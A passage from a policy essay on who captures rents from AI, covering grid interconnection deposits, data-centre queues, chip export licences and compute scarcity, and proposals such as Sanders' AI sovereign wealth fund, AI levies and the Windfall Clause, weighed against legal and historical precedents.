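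Developers now have to put up more money as they advance. Consider a 100-megawatt solar farm whose share of the upgrades is $20 million. The first amount below comes from Pierce Atwood's *FERC Makes Meaningful Revisions to Interconnection Process with Order No. 2023*, and the later ones follow from the percentages in Linklaters' *FERC Adopts Major Interconnection Process Reforms*:

1. Entry: the developer pays a $150,000 study deposit and a first readiness deposit, and proves that it controls most of the site.
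2. Final study: the readiness deposit rises to as much as $2 million, or 10 percent of the upgrade cost.
3. Signing: the developer puts down $4 million, or 20 percent.

A developer that withdraws before finishing its project may have to pay a penalty. Suppose a completed project would bring a profit of $5 million and the penalty is $1 million. A speculator with a 1 in 10 chance of completing the project expects to gain $0.5 million and lose $0.9 million, so it doesn't apply. A developer with an 8 in 10 chance expects to gain $4 million and lose $0.2 million, so it applies. Officials don't have to judge whose plans are better, which the FCC had to do in its hearings. But a small company with a good project may be unable to raise the deposit, and FERC decided not to accept a signed contract to sell the electricity in place of the deposit.

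Miners and homesteaders proved they were serious by working their claims, and lost them if they stopped. That work was wasted if the ground was poor, whereas a forfeited deposit on a grid connection is money somebody else can use. But a deposit is a weaker test of use, because a company that can afford it might keep a connection it barely uses.

The new rules seem to have cleared out many weak projects. Zhang and Talley (2026) argue in *733 GW Withdrew from U.S. Interconnection Queues in 2025* that higher deposits have made it too expensive for developers to apply everywhere and see what works. Berkeley Lab more cautiously says the reforms "may have played a role" alongside market conditions, according to the American Public Power Association. Congress cut tax credits for wind and solar power in 2025, which would also have led developers to withdraw. Wilson (2026) finds in *US interconnection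 queue reforms make impact as withdrawn capacity tops 1.8 TW* that renewables and batteries make up most of the capacity withdrawn by projects that joined the queues since 2020. Withdrawals are only an indirect measure of success because the aim is to connect good projects sooner.

### Data centres join the queue

Order 2023 covers power stations, but data centres and other large users have mostly applied to local utilities, under state rules and any procedures the utility had. A developer could ask several utilities to supply the same project, and each might then plan power lines for a data centre that would never be built in its area.

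AI has made this a much bigger problem. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states and Washington, D.C., expects peak demand to grow by 32 gigawatts between 2024 and 2030, with data centres accounting for 30 of them. In October 2025 the Energy Secretary, Chris Wright, directed FERC to consider national rules for connecting large users. In June 2026 FERC instead ordered each of the six regional grid operators under its authority to justify its rules or propose changes. FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026), which was addressed to PJM, suggested terms for users of 50 megawatts or more:

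- a non-refundable application fee, and readiness tests that get stricter at each stage
- disclosure of similar requests for the same customer
- a study lasting no more than 60 to 90 days
- an agreement that protects other customers from paying for upgrades if the data centre never arrives
- time for companies with existing deals to complete them

The last of these is a mild form of grandfathering. Wilson and Li (*FERC Directs Grid Operators to Reform Procedures for Large Loads*, 2026) think separate orders are more likely than a national rule to survive challenges by states. Federal authority is limited because Congress left the states in charge of retail electricity sales and decisions about where to build.

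PJM proposed cutting power to new data centres first during shortages unless they brought their own generation. Existing users would have kept their priority, much as the first person to divert a western stream did. FERC rejected most of the plan on 9 October because it intruded on state authority and might be discriminatory (Howland 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*).

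On 16 November PJM (2026) proposed studying new power stations and large users together, in one year instead of two, with stricter and earlier readiness tests. Miller (2026), writing for an association of corporate energy buyers, argues in *The Mid-Atlantic region needs energy solutions* that this would slow both down. PJM asked for a decision by mid-March 2027. Other grid operators have filed different plans, so the rules for connecting data centres are still unsettled.

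Deposits that deter a solar developer may be too small to deter an AI company. If connecting a year earlier is worth $100 million, a company might hold places in five regions' connection queues and pay $1 million to give up each of the four it doesn't need. The Energy Department has asked for a way to track whether each project enters service, shrinks or gets cancelled, so that the customers responsible bear the costs (Howland's *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs* (2026)). A grid operator could use the same records to enforce a rule that customers must use the capacity they hold, and to give idle capacity to others.

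A grid connection is also valuable because regulators hold down the price of the electricity it supplies. *Photons = Tokens* (Litowitz, Polson and Sokolov, 2026) argues that industrial users pay less than the electricity's full cost to society, which subsidises AI companies' shareholders. The paper doesn't estimate the gap, but it cites a projection that AI will use up to 326 terawatt-hours in the United States in 2028. At the top of that range, each cent per kilowatt-hour of underpricing would be worth about $3.3 billion that year.

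### Data centres on federal land

The US government has begun offering some of its land for data centres. In July 2025 the Energy Department chose four sites: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. Private developers compete for leases, and the winners pay to build and run the data centres. In October 2025 the Air Force offered more than 3,000 acres on five bases. Tenants on military land generally have to pay fair market value, in cash or in kind.

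Unlike a mining patent, a lease leaves the government with the land when the term ends. But the conditions can change between administrations. In January 2025 President Biden ordered agencies to require new clean power from data centres on federal sites, and President Trump revoked that order in July. The clean-power requirement would probably have lowered the rent developers offered, just as a duty to broadcast local news lowers bids for a channel.

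### Export licences and who gains from them

The Commerce Department has required licences to export the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Chinese companies could still rent time on such chips in other countries. In the terms used earlier for oil and gas, the government restricted the stock but left the flow open. Since 19 November 2026, exporters have also needed a licence for advanced chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...*

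A licence can create rent by limiting how many sellers reach a market. Suppose a chip usually sells for 100, which covers its costs and a normal return, but Chinese buyers who can't get enough chips will pay 140. A company licensed to sell to them earns 40 in rent on each chip, although the licence cost it little.

A government can try to take that rent. In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the United States received 25 percent of the revenue. In the example, the government would take 35 of the 140 and leave the company with 5. Because the charge applies to revenue, like a gross mining royalty, it can turn a small profit into a loss. The Constitution bars taxes on exports, so in January 2026 the administration turned to a tariff on chips that enter the United States on their way to China.

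Firms can also spend heavily competing for licences. The economist Anne Krueger estimated in 1974 that rents from import licences had reached about 15 percent of Turkey's national output in 1968. Where governments gave licences in proportion to factory size, firms had a reason to build factories they didn't need. Governments require chip licences for security reasons, which may justify the cost, but companies still have good reason to lobby for them.

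### When compute earns rent

A fixed number of chips doesn't guarantee rent. Song (2026), in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, shows that capacity must actually limit output. Suppose a group of competing data centres can answer 100 questions a minute, and each answer costs $1 to produce:

| Questions customers would ask at $1 | Price | Income above running cost, per minute |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | $1 | $0 |
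| 150 | $3, which cuts demand to 100 | $200 |

The chips are the same in both rows. In the first row, some chips sit idle and competition holds the price at cost. In the second, customers bid against each other for the 100 answers. If chips and buildings cost $120 a minute, including a normal return, the remaining $80 of the $200 is rent.

Song compares two ways compute might develop. In one, people want a fixed amount of AI output, and compute earns a constant share of the production cost. As better technology shrinks that cost towards zero, the rent on compute falls from 64 to almost nothing in Song's simulation. In the other, capacity keeps limiting output, and the rent rises from 446 to 607. These numbers come from a model that assumes competition, not from data. A chip company without close rivals could keep prices high even if capacity were idle.

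Cheap AI could also push up the rent on things that nobody can make more of, such as land. In Song's model, this happens only if AI uses fewer resources in total. Suppose an economy has resources worth 100 and uses 40 to make 40 units of AI output. The other 60 goes to ordinary goods, and people spend the same amount on renting land. If AI becomes twice as efficient and people want 60 units, making them takes only 30, so spending on ordinary goods and land rent each rise to 70. If people want 100 units, making them takes 50, and both fall to 50.

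It is harder to tell which input limits AI in practice. Litowitz and colleagues conclude that in 2024 it was hardware, because the electricity AI used could have produced about 350 times as many tokens (the word fragments that language models process) as they estimate it did. But AI had already used that electricity, so the gap can't show that there was spare power. The gap probably reflects electricity used for training, as well as rough estimates. The grid operator PJM now says that neither power stations nor transmission lines are being added quickly enough. Where chips can't run for lack of electricity, more of the rent will go to whoever has a grid connection.

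### Should governments give people compute?

Some governments already give compute to researchers. The US National AI Research Resource began as a pilot in 2024 and offers free time on public and donated commercial machines to researchers whose proposals pass review. Britain and New York State have built computers for similar purposes. The best argument for this is that research benefits people who never pay for it, so a company may outbid a university even when the university's work is worth more to the public. Researchers who study AI companies' products may also need machines that those companies don't control.

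In 2024 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, suggested that everyone might get a share of a future model's compute, to use, resell or donate, in place of a basic income. Litowitz and colleagues calculate that the 326 terawatt-hours projected for 2028 could produce about 225,000 tokens a day for every person on Earth, or 82 million a year. An equal share would sell for $82 a year at $1 per million tokens, or $820 at $10. Distributing all the compute this way would leave none for training or paying customers, though more efficient chips would make the shares larger.

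One objection to providing compute directly is that people would rather have cash, since anyone with $82 can buy the compute or something more useful. Song accepts this, but points out that direct provision is the cheapest way to make sure everyone has a minimum amount of compute, because some people would spend the cash on other things. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, expect AI to make scientific ideas so easy to produce that laboratories and clinical trials become the main limit. A biologist might then prefer money for experiments.

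Letting people resell their compute shares would remove much of the difference. Suppose two people each get 10 hours, and an hour is worth $1 to the first and $5 to the second. If the first sells all 10 hours to the second, they are $40 better off in total, and a ban on resale would prevent that gain. But a share that people can sell is close to cash whose value depends on the price of compute. That link to the price might be an advantage if compute became very valuable while wages fell, because the share would gain value as people earned less from work.

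Cash can also raise prices without increasing supply when capacity is full. If the government gave customers in the earlier example money to spend on AI, they would bid the price above $3 and still get only 100 answers, so the extra money would go to the data centres' owners. Adding capacity for 50 more answers would lower the running price to $1, but investors who had to pay for the chips would not build that much on their own. Public compute could lower prices if it added to the total supply. If the government instead outbid companies for the same chips or grid connections, it would change who got the compute without producing more.

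## Proposals for a public share of AI returns, tested against the precedents

Most American proposals would share out AI companies' stock or income, not their computing time. The smallest would be worth a few dollars a year to each American, and the largest about $1,000.

### Half the stock of every large AI company

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the largest proposal, S. 4825, in June 2026. The text of the U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* applies to any company that takes in more than $200 million a year from these activities:

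- AI data centres, including sites above 20 megawatts with the dense power supply or liquid cooling that AI chips need
- chips, computers and networks for AI
- AI models that took at least 10^25 operations to train
- robots that use AI to work with some independence

Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026) reports that the plan would reach Amazon, Nvidia, Microsoft and SpaceX as well as OpenAI and Anthropic. Companies with other lines of business would have 90 days to separate them from AI, which could be very hard for a company that uses AI in everything it sells.

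Each company would pay a one-time tax in new shares, enough to give the government half of the total. As American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* explains, a company with 100 shares would have to create another 100. If the original shares were worth $10 each and the company was still worth $1,000 afterwards, each share would then be worth $5. A 10 percent stake worth $100 would become a 5 percent stake worth $50. If the company later gave 10 new shares to its staff, it would have to give the government 10 more.

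The shares would go into a fund run by seven commissioners, whom the president would choose from congressional leaders' lists and the Senate would confirm. The commissioners would vote the shares and elect as many directors to each company's board as those votes allowed. These directors would promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, even at the company's expense, and other shareholders could not sue them for it. With exactly half the votes, the commissioners could block any decision that needed a majority of shareholders but could not pass one alone.

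### Where would $1,000 a year come from?

Sanders estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion at current share prices (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*), or $20,600 for each of about 340 million Americans. The bill would authorise Congress to spend 5 percent of the fund's value each year, which is $350 billion, or $1,030 per person. Congress would have to approve the money every year, as Alaska's legislature does with its dividend, and could spend it on health care or housing instead of dividends.

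Sanders expects the companies' dividends to cover the payments, though he acknowledged to reporters that many AI firms make no profit (Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026)). Private shareholders would own the other half of each company and receive the same dividends, so the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year to give the fund $350 billion. The Congressional Research Service projects that all AI investment in the United States in 2026 will be close to $600 billion, so dividends on this scale would leave much less money for investment.

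The fund could also sell shares. The bill's text says only that payments may not require a sale, although Roll Call and Axios both report that it forbids sales. Bearer-Friend and Polcz, the law professors who devised the tax, expect regular sales and think the fund would keep its influence (*What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left*). But if the fund sold 5 percent of its shares each year, its stake in each company would fall from 50 percent to 30 percent after ten years and 18 percent after twenty. The yearly payment could stay about the same if share prices rose by about 5 percent a year, but the fund would lose most of its votes.

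Axios also objects that the tax would dilute ordinary people's pensions. Suppose a saver has $100,000 in an S&P 500 fund, about $40,000 of it in large companies with significant AI business. If the tax applied to everything those companies do, the saver would lose $20,000, slightly less than one person's $20,600 share of the public fund. People with less than about $100,000 in shares would therefore gain on paper, and people with much more would lose. The loss would be smaller in practice, because the tax covers only AI businesses. But the saver could not sell a share of the public fund as they can a pension fund's shares.

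### OpenAI's 5 percent and the president's partnership

In April 2026 OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund that would give every citizen "a stake in AI-driven economic growth". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, met Sanders in June and agreed that the public should own part of the companies, but would not support a 50 percent share (Munis, *Make AI work for ordinary people*, 2026). The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026) reports that OpenAI was in early talks in July about giving the government a 5 percent stake. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* describes a donation of 1 to 5 percent, which OpenAI had discussed with the White House for more than a year.

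The Star's *Three ways Trump could get a stake in AI firms* (2026) reported in June that OpenAI was aiming for a valuation of up to $1 trillion when it sold shares to the public. The table also uses an earlier valuation of $852 billion.

| Public stake | Total value | Value per American | Yearly payment at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of OpenAI at $852 billion | $42.6 billion | $125 | $6 |
| 5% of OpenAI at $1 trillion | $50 billion | $147 | $7 |
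| 5% of every company that S. 4825 covers | $700 billion | $2,060 | $103 |
| 50% of every company that S. 4825 covers | $7 trillion | $20,600 | $1,030 |

President Trump has wanted a national fund since before he began talking about AI stakes. In February 2025 he ordered officials to produce a plan for one within 90 days (Reason (2026)). By July 2026 the administration had made little progress on it, but had struck 30 investment deals worth $27 billion with companies such as Intel and U.S. Steel (Fortune (2026)). Trump told reporters in June that a public partnership with AI companies "would be a beautiful thing" (Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). His officials disagreed about its form. Munis, citing Semafor, reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick favoured a sovereign wealth fund, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put the shares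 into Trump Accounts, investment accounts for children. The White House had published no details by the end of July.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January, according to *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale. S. 4825 will lapse when the current Congress ends, so Sanders would have to reintroduce it. It had no co-sponsors when he first introduced it, and Trump could veto it. But the idea of public stakes has spread beyond Sanders. International Business Times' *Trump's Corporate Investments Find Unexpected Fans Among Democrats* (2026) reports that some Democrats now see potential in government stakes, while others question how Trump negotiated his.

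### Levies on revenue, tokens and electricity

Anthropic has proposed "national sovereign wealth funds with stakes in AI", a phrase that Sanders quotes in his summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put more emphasis on taxes. In a June 2026 essay quoted by Roll Call, he suggested that taxes on AI companies or on capital gains could pay for a basic income if AI permanently reduced the demand for workers. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) reports that Amodei has also suggested a 3 percent levy on revenue from the use of models. On revenue of $100 billion, that would raise $3 billion, or about $9 per American.

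Others would charge by the token. The investor Mark Cuban suggested a federal charge, and Mallory McMorrow, a Senate candidate in Michigan, included a token tax in a plan to support displaced workers. But a fixed charge could soon exceed the price of the tokens, which has been falling about two-hundredfold a year, according to a critic Wossnig cites. At that rate, if a million tokens cost $1 and the tax on them is 10 cents, a year later they would cost half a cent and the tax would be 20 times the price. Companies also decide how to divide text into tokens, so they could reduce the tax by using fewer, larger ones. A percentage of the price, such as Amodei's 3 percent, avoids both problems.

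Senator Elizabeth Warren has argued for taxing the energy that data centres use. At one cent per kilowatt-hour, the tax could raise about $3.3 billion in 2028, or just under $10 per American. It would also encourage companies to use less electricity, which a tax on profits would not do. Representative Greg Casar's AI Tax and Work Protection Act would tax certain uses of AI, especially those that lead to job cuts, and pay for jobs in fields such as childcare and construction (Thomson Reuters). Congressional Republicans have said little about any new AI tax, according to a tax adviser quoted in Leddy's *Republicans hesitant on AI taxes, says expert*.

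The Windfall Clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, needs no new law. A company would promise in advance to give away part of its profits if they ever became enormous. Suppose it promised 1 percent of any profit between 0.1 and 1 percent of world output, and 20 percent of anything above that. With world output at $120 trillion, the promise would start to apply at a profit of $120 billion:

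| Yearly profit | Payment | Per person worldwide |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $0 | $0 |
| $500 billion | $3.8 billion | $0.46 |
| $2 trillion | $171 billion | $21 |

Companies may be more willing to promise the public a share of AI profits while those profits seem unlikely. But a company may try to get out of the promise once it makes the money. In 2019 OpenAI capped what its investors could earn, and in 2025 it restructured and dropped the cap.

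### What did the public own first?

Sanders's bill cites the Alaskan and Texan funds as precedents, and he has also pointed to Norway. All three governments owned or controlled land or minerals before companies wanted them, and could refuse access to anyone who would not pay. No American government owned the world's books and websites or could have refused OpenAI permission to read them.

| Proposal | What the public held beforehand | Closest precedent |
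|---|---|---|
| S. 4825 | Knowledge that anyone could use, but no title to it | Alaska's oil, which fits poorly |
| OpenAI's donation | Nothing that it gave in return, at least officially | A gift |
| Shares in return for federal help | Grants, land or permission | Leases and royalties, which fit well |
| Tax on profits or revenue | The power to tax | Norway's special oil tax |
| Tax on electricity | Control over grid connections | A charge for using a scarce public licence |
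| Windfall Clause | Nothing | A private contract |

Sanders argues that AI is "a public resource", because its value comes from books, art, conversations and scientific research that developers mostly used without permission or payment. Governments paid for some of that research. Bearer-Friend and Polcz add that the models would be worthless without the public's data.

Law professor Ilya Somin replies in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* (2026) that the same reasoning would justify taking almost anything, since a refrigerator or a scholar's book also depends on centuries of science. AI companies also contribute a great deal of their own. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent about $420 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service.

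Neither argument shows how much of the value belongs to whom, since a model would be equally worthless without text or without chips. Somin is right that a contribution from everybody does not make a government the owner. But his examples do not rule out a tax, since governments also tax refrigerator makers, partly to pay for the schools and research those companies depend on. The contribution of common knowledge seems to be a reasonable argument for taxing AI profits, but a weak one for claiming any particular share of the stock.

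Somin also notes that S. 4825 would pay nothing to the particular writers whose work a company took illegally. A royalty on training text could pay them. Congress has long let musicians record other people's songs for a set fee, and it could give developers a clear legal right to train on copyrighted work on similar terms. It would then be selling protection from lawsuits, which it controls. But the money would go to authors, so people who had published nothing would get none of it.

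A government has a stronger claim to shares when a company wants something from it. Intel got federal grants in return for its stock, and U.S. Steel's buyer got approval for a merger. Officials could also ask for shares in return for a data-centre lease on federal land. This would be close to what Alaska does with oil, provided that the price reflects the land's value rather than the company's need for the officials' goodwill.

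### Would S. 4825 be a taking?

The Congressional Research Service says only that companies or their shareholders may challenge the bill's constitutionality. The result would depend largely on whether judges saw the bill as a tax or a seizure of property.

Somin thinks Sanders's proposed tax is plainly a seizure. He wrote before Sanders released the text, but already knew that the tax would take half the stock and that Sanders wanted control. He argues that if calling something a tax were enough to make it one, a government could take over a house and call that a tax payable in rights to use the land.

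Bearer-Friend and Polcz rely on a 1929 case in which the Supreme Court let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells, which the state put back in Chesapeake Bay for young oysters to grow on. The case is good authority that a tax need not be in cash. It gives less support for the size and nature of the tax they propose, because the oyster packers gave up only about a tenth of their empty shells and Maryland got no say in their business. The raisin growers in *Horne*, who had to give up nearly half a crop, may be a closer comparison, though the government could answer that the raisin programme was never a tax.

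Using new shares helps the government's case a little, because no shareholder would have to hand one over and companies often dilute their owners by issuing more. But a company normally gets money or work in return for new shares. Here it would get nothing, and it could not choose to pay the tax in cash. A court would most likely find a taking, though nobody has tested a tax like this one. The government would then owe the owners roughly what they had lost, which is $7 trillion on Sanders's estimate, so the public would have paid full price for the shares.

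A second constitutional problem is that Congress must divide any "direct" tax among the states by population, and judges might count a tax on owning shares as direct. Sanders calls his tax an excise on AI activity, perhaps to avoid this requirement.

Congress could get much of the money more safely by taxing profits. The economist Dean Baker has observed that the 21 percent corporate tax already works like a public share in every company (Avi-Yonah (2026), in *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?*). Suppose an AI company makes a profit of 100. It pays 21 in tax and distributes the other 79, half of it to Sanders's fund:

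| | Treasury | Fund | Private owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate tax alone | 21 | 0 | 79 |
| Corporate tax and S. 4825 | 21 | 39.5 | 39.5 |
| Profit tax of 60.5% | 60.5 | 0 | 39.5 |

The 60.5 percent rate is below the 78 percent that Norway charges on oil profits. But a profits tax brings the government nothing while companies report losses, and it carries no shareholder votes. Stock would also give the government a share of the rise in a company's value before any profit appears, which may be when owners make most of their gain.

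OpenAI's donation would avoid the takings problem if it were voluntary, but Bearer-Friend and Polcz doubt that it would be. They call such deals a form of bribery to delay regulation, and warn that this administration or the next could quietly undo them. OpenAI could also use the donation to resist a later tax by arguing that it had already paid the public in stock. Broadcasters made a similar argument in 1989, when they fought a spectrum fee by pointing to their public service.

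### Can a shareholder regulate?

American Action Forum, which favours free markets, argues that a government with seats on AI companies' boards would regulate them badly. The companies could use their government connections to get rules that kept out new competitors, and customers might choose a supplier because of those connections. The same commissioners would also be represented on the boards of companies that are supposed to compete. S. 4825 forbids them to coordinate the companies' behaviour, but since all the directors would have the same goals, it would be hard to tell coordination from ordinary voting.

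A government that earns money from AI profits has another conflict of interest. Suppose a safety rule would prevent 12 worth of harm to the public and reduce AI profits by 10. The rule is worth having, but a government that owned half the shares could lose up to 5 in dividends, and the commissioners' payments to voters would shrink. Taxes create the same conflict to a lesser degree, since a government that collects 21 percent of profits would lose 2.1. A 60.5 percent profit tax would be as bad in this respect as a 21 percent tax combined with half ownership.

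Avi-Yonah, a tax law professor, agrees that a regulator with shares may have divided loyalties, and expects voters to blame it if AI causes serious harm. He still thinks control is the best reason for a public stake. He would give the government a golden share, which carries a veto over important decisions, as Britain did when it privatised utilities. The government could then block a dangerous decision without depending on the company's profits. Somin answers that ordinary laws can restrict dangerous uses, and that people who want public control should imagine their political opponents exercising it.

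Supporters of S. 4825 reply that private owners have conflicts of interest too, and that the commissioners would work under published rules. No more than four commissioners could belong to one party, none could own AI shares, and they would have to publish their votes every quarter. Bearer-Friend and Polcz compare the commission to the Federal Reserve and argue that companies would be safer relying on a law than on a president's goodwill. They point out that federal officials had already forced Anthropic to take its Fable model offline abruptly. *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* (Wilkins and Tucker, 2026) also argues that critics overlook the civic benefits of public stakes.

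These rules would help, but the bill relies heavily on presidents being unable to fire commissioners without good cause. The Supreme Court has weakened such protection at other agencies since 2020. The protection also covers only the commissioners, while Congress, which would write AI law, would decide how to spend the fund's $350 billion.

### Whose public?

Sanders's bill states that the wealth from AI "must benefit humanity", but it would give the money to Americans. If all 8.2 billion people shared the $7 trillion, each would have about $850, or $43 a year. People everywhere wrote the text used to train AI, so the argument from common knowledge supports this smaller worldwide payment better than the larger one to Americans. But no international body could collect the money, and countries have yet to share any revenue even from the international seabed.

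Countries that import AI have a different problem. Wossnig studied it by simulating an economy in which machines gradually take over work. In one version, the country's residents own the AI, as in the United States. In the other, which resembles Britain, foreigners own it and collect the rent as a licence fee.

The best tax depends on whether residents or foreigners own the AI. Where residents own it, taxing wealth can spread the gains. In the simulation, this reduced the Gini coefficient for wealth from 0.63 to about 0.15, on a scale where 0 means everyone owns the same amount and 1 means one person owns everything. Where foreigners own the AI, a tax on residents' wealth cannot reach the owners, who use their income to buy up the country's capital and eventually own about 70 percent of it.

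Suppose a British company takes in 150, spends 40 on wages and other costs, and pays a fee of 100 to an American AI company whose own costs are 30. The British company's profit is 10, so a 25 percent corporate tax raises 2.5. That tax misses the AI company's rent of 70, which leaves the country as part of the British company's costs. A tax on computers in Britain also misses the rent if the computers are abroad. Wossnig finds that Britain could reach it by withholding part of the fee as it crosses the border, or by taxing the AI company's revenue from British customers. At 10 percent, either tax would raise 10. The AI company might raise its price in response, but it could not raise it much if it already charged as much as customers would pay.

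The results depend on the assumptions that the economy produces at full capacity and, in most runs, that the AI rent stays fixed at about an eighth of output. When Wossnig lets the rent grow to a quarter of output or more, foreigners end up owning almost all the capital. The simulation is better evidence of which taxes fail to capture the rent than of how large the rent will be.

Britain faces constraints on using either tax. Its tax treaty with the United States generally lets only the recipient's country tax royalties, so withholding part of a licence fee paid to an American company could breach the treaty. A tax on revenue is easier to reconcile with the treaty, and in 2020 Britain introduced one at 2 percent for large search engines, social networks and online marketplaces. But American governments have threatened tariffs on countries that tax American technology companies this way. Britain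 has also put £500 million, about £7 per resident, into a fund that invests in British AI companies.
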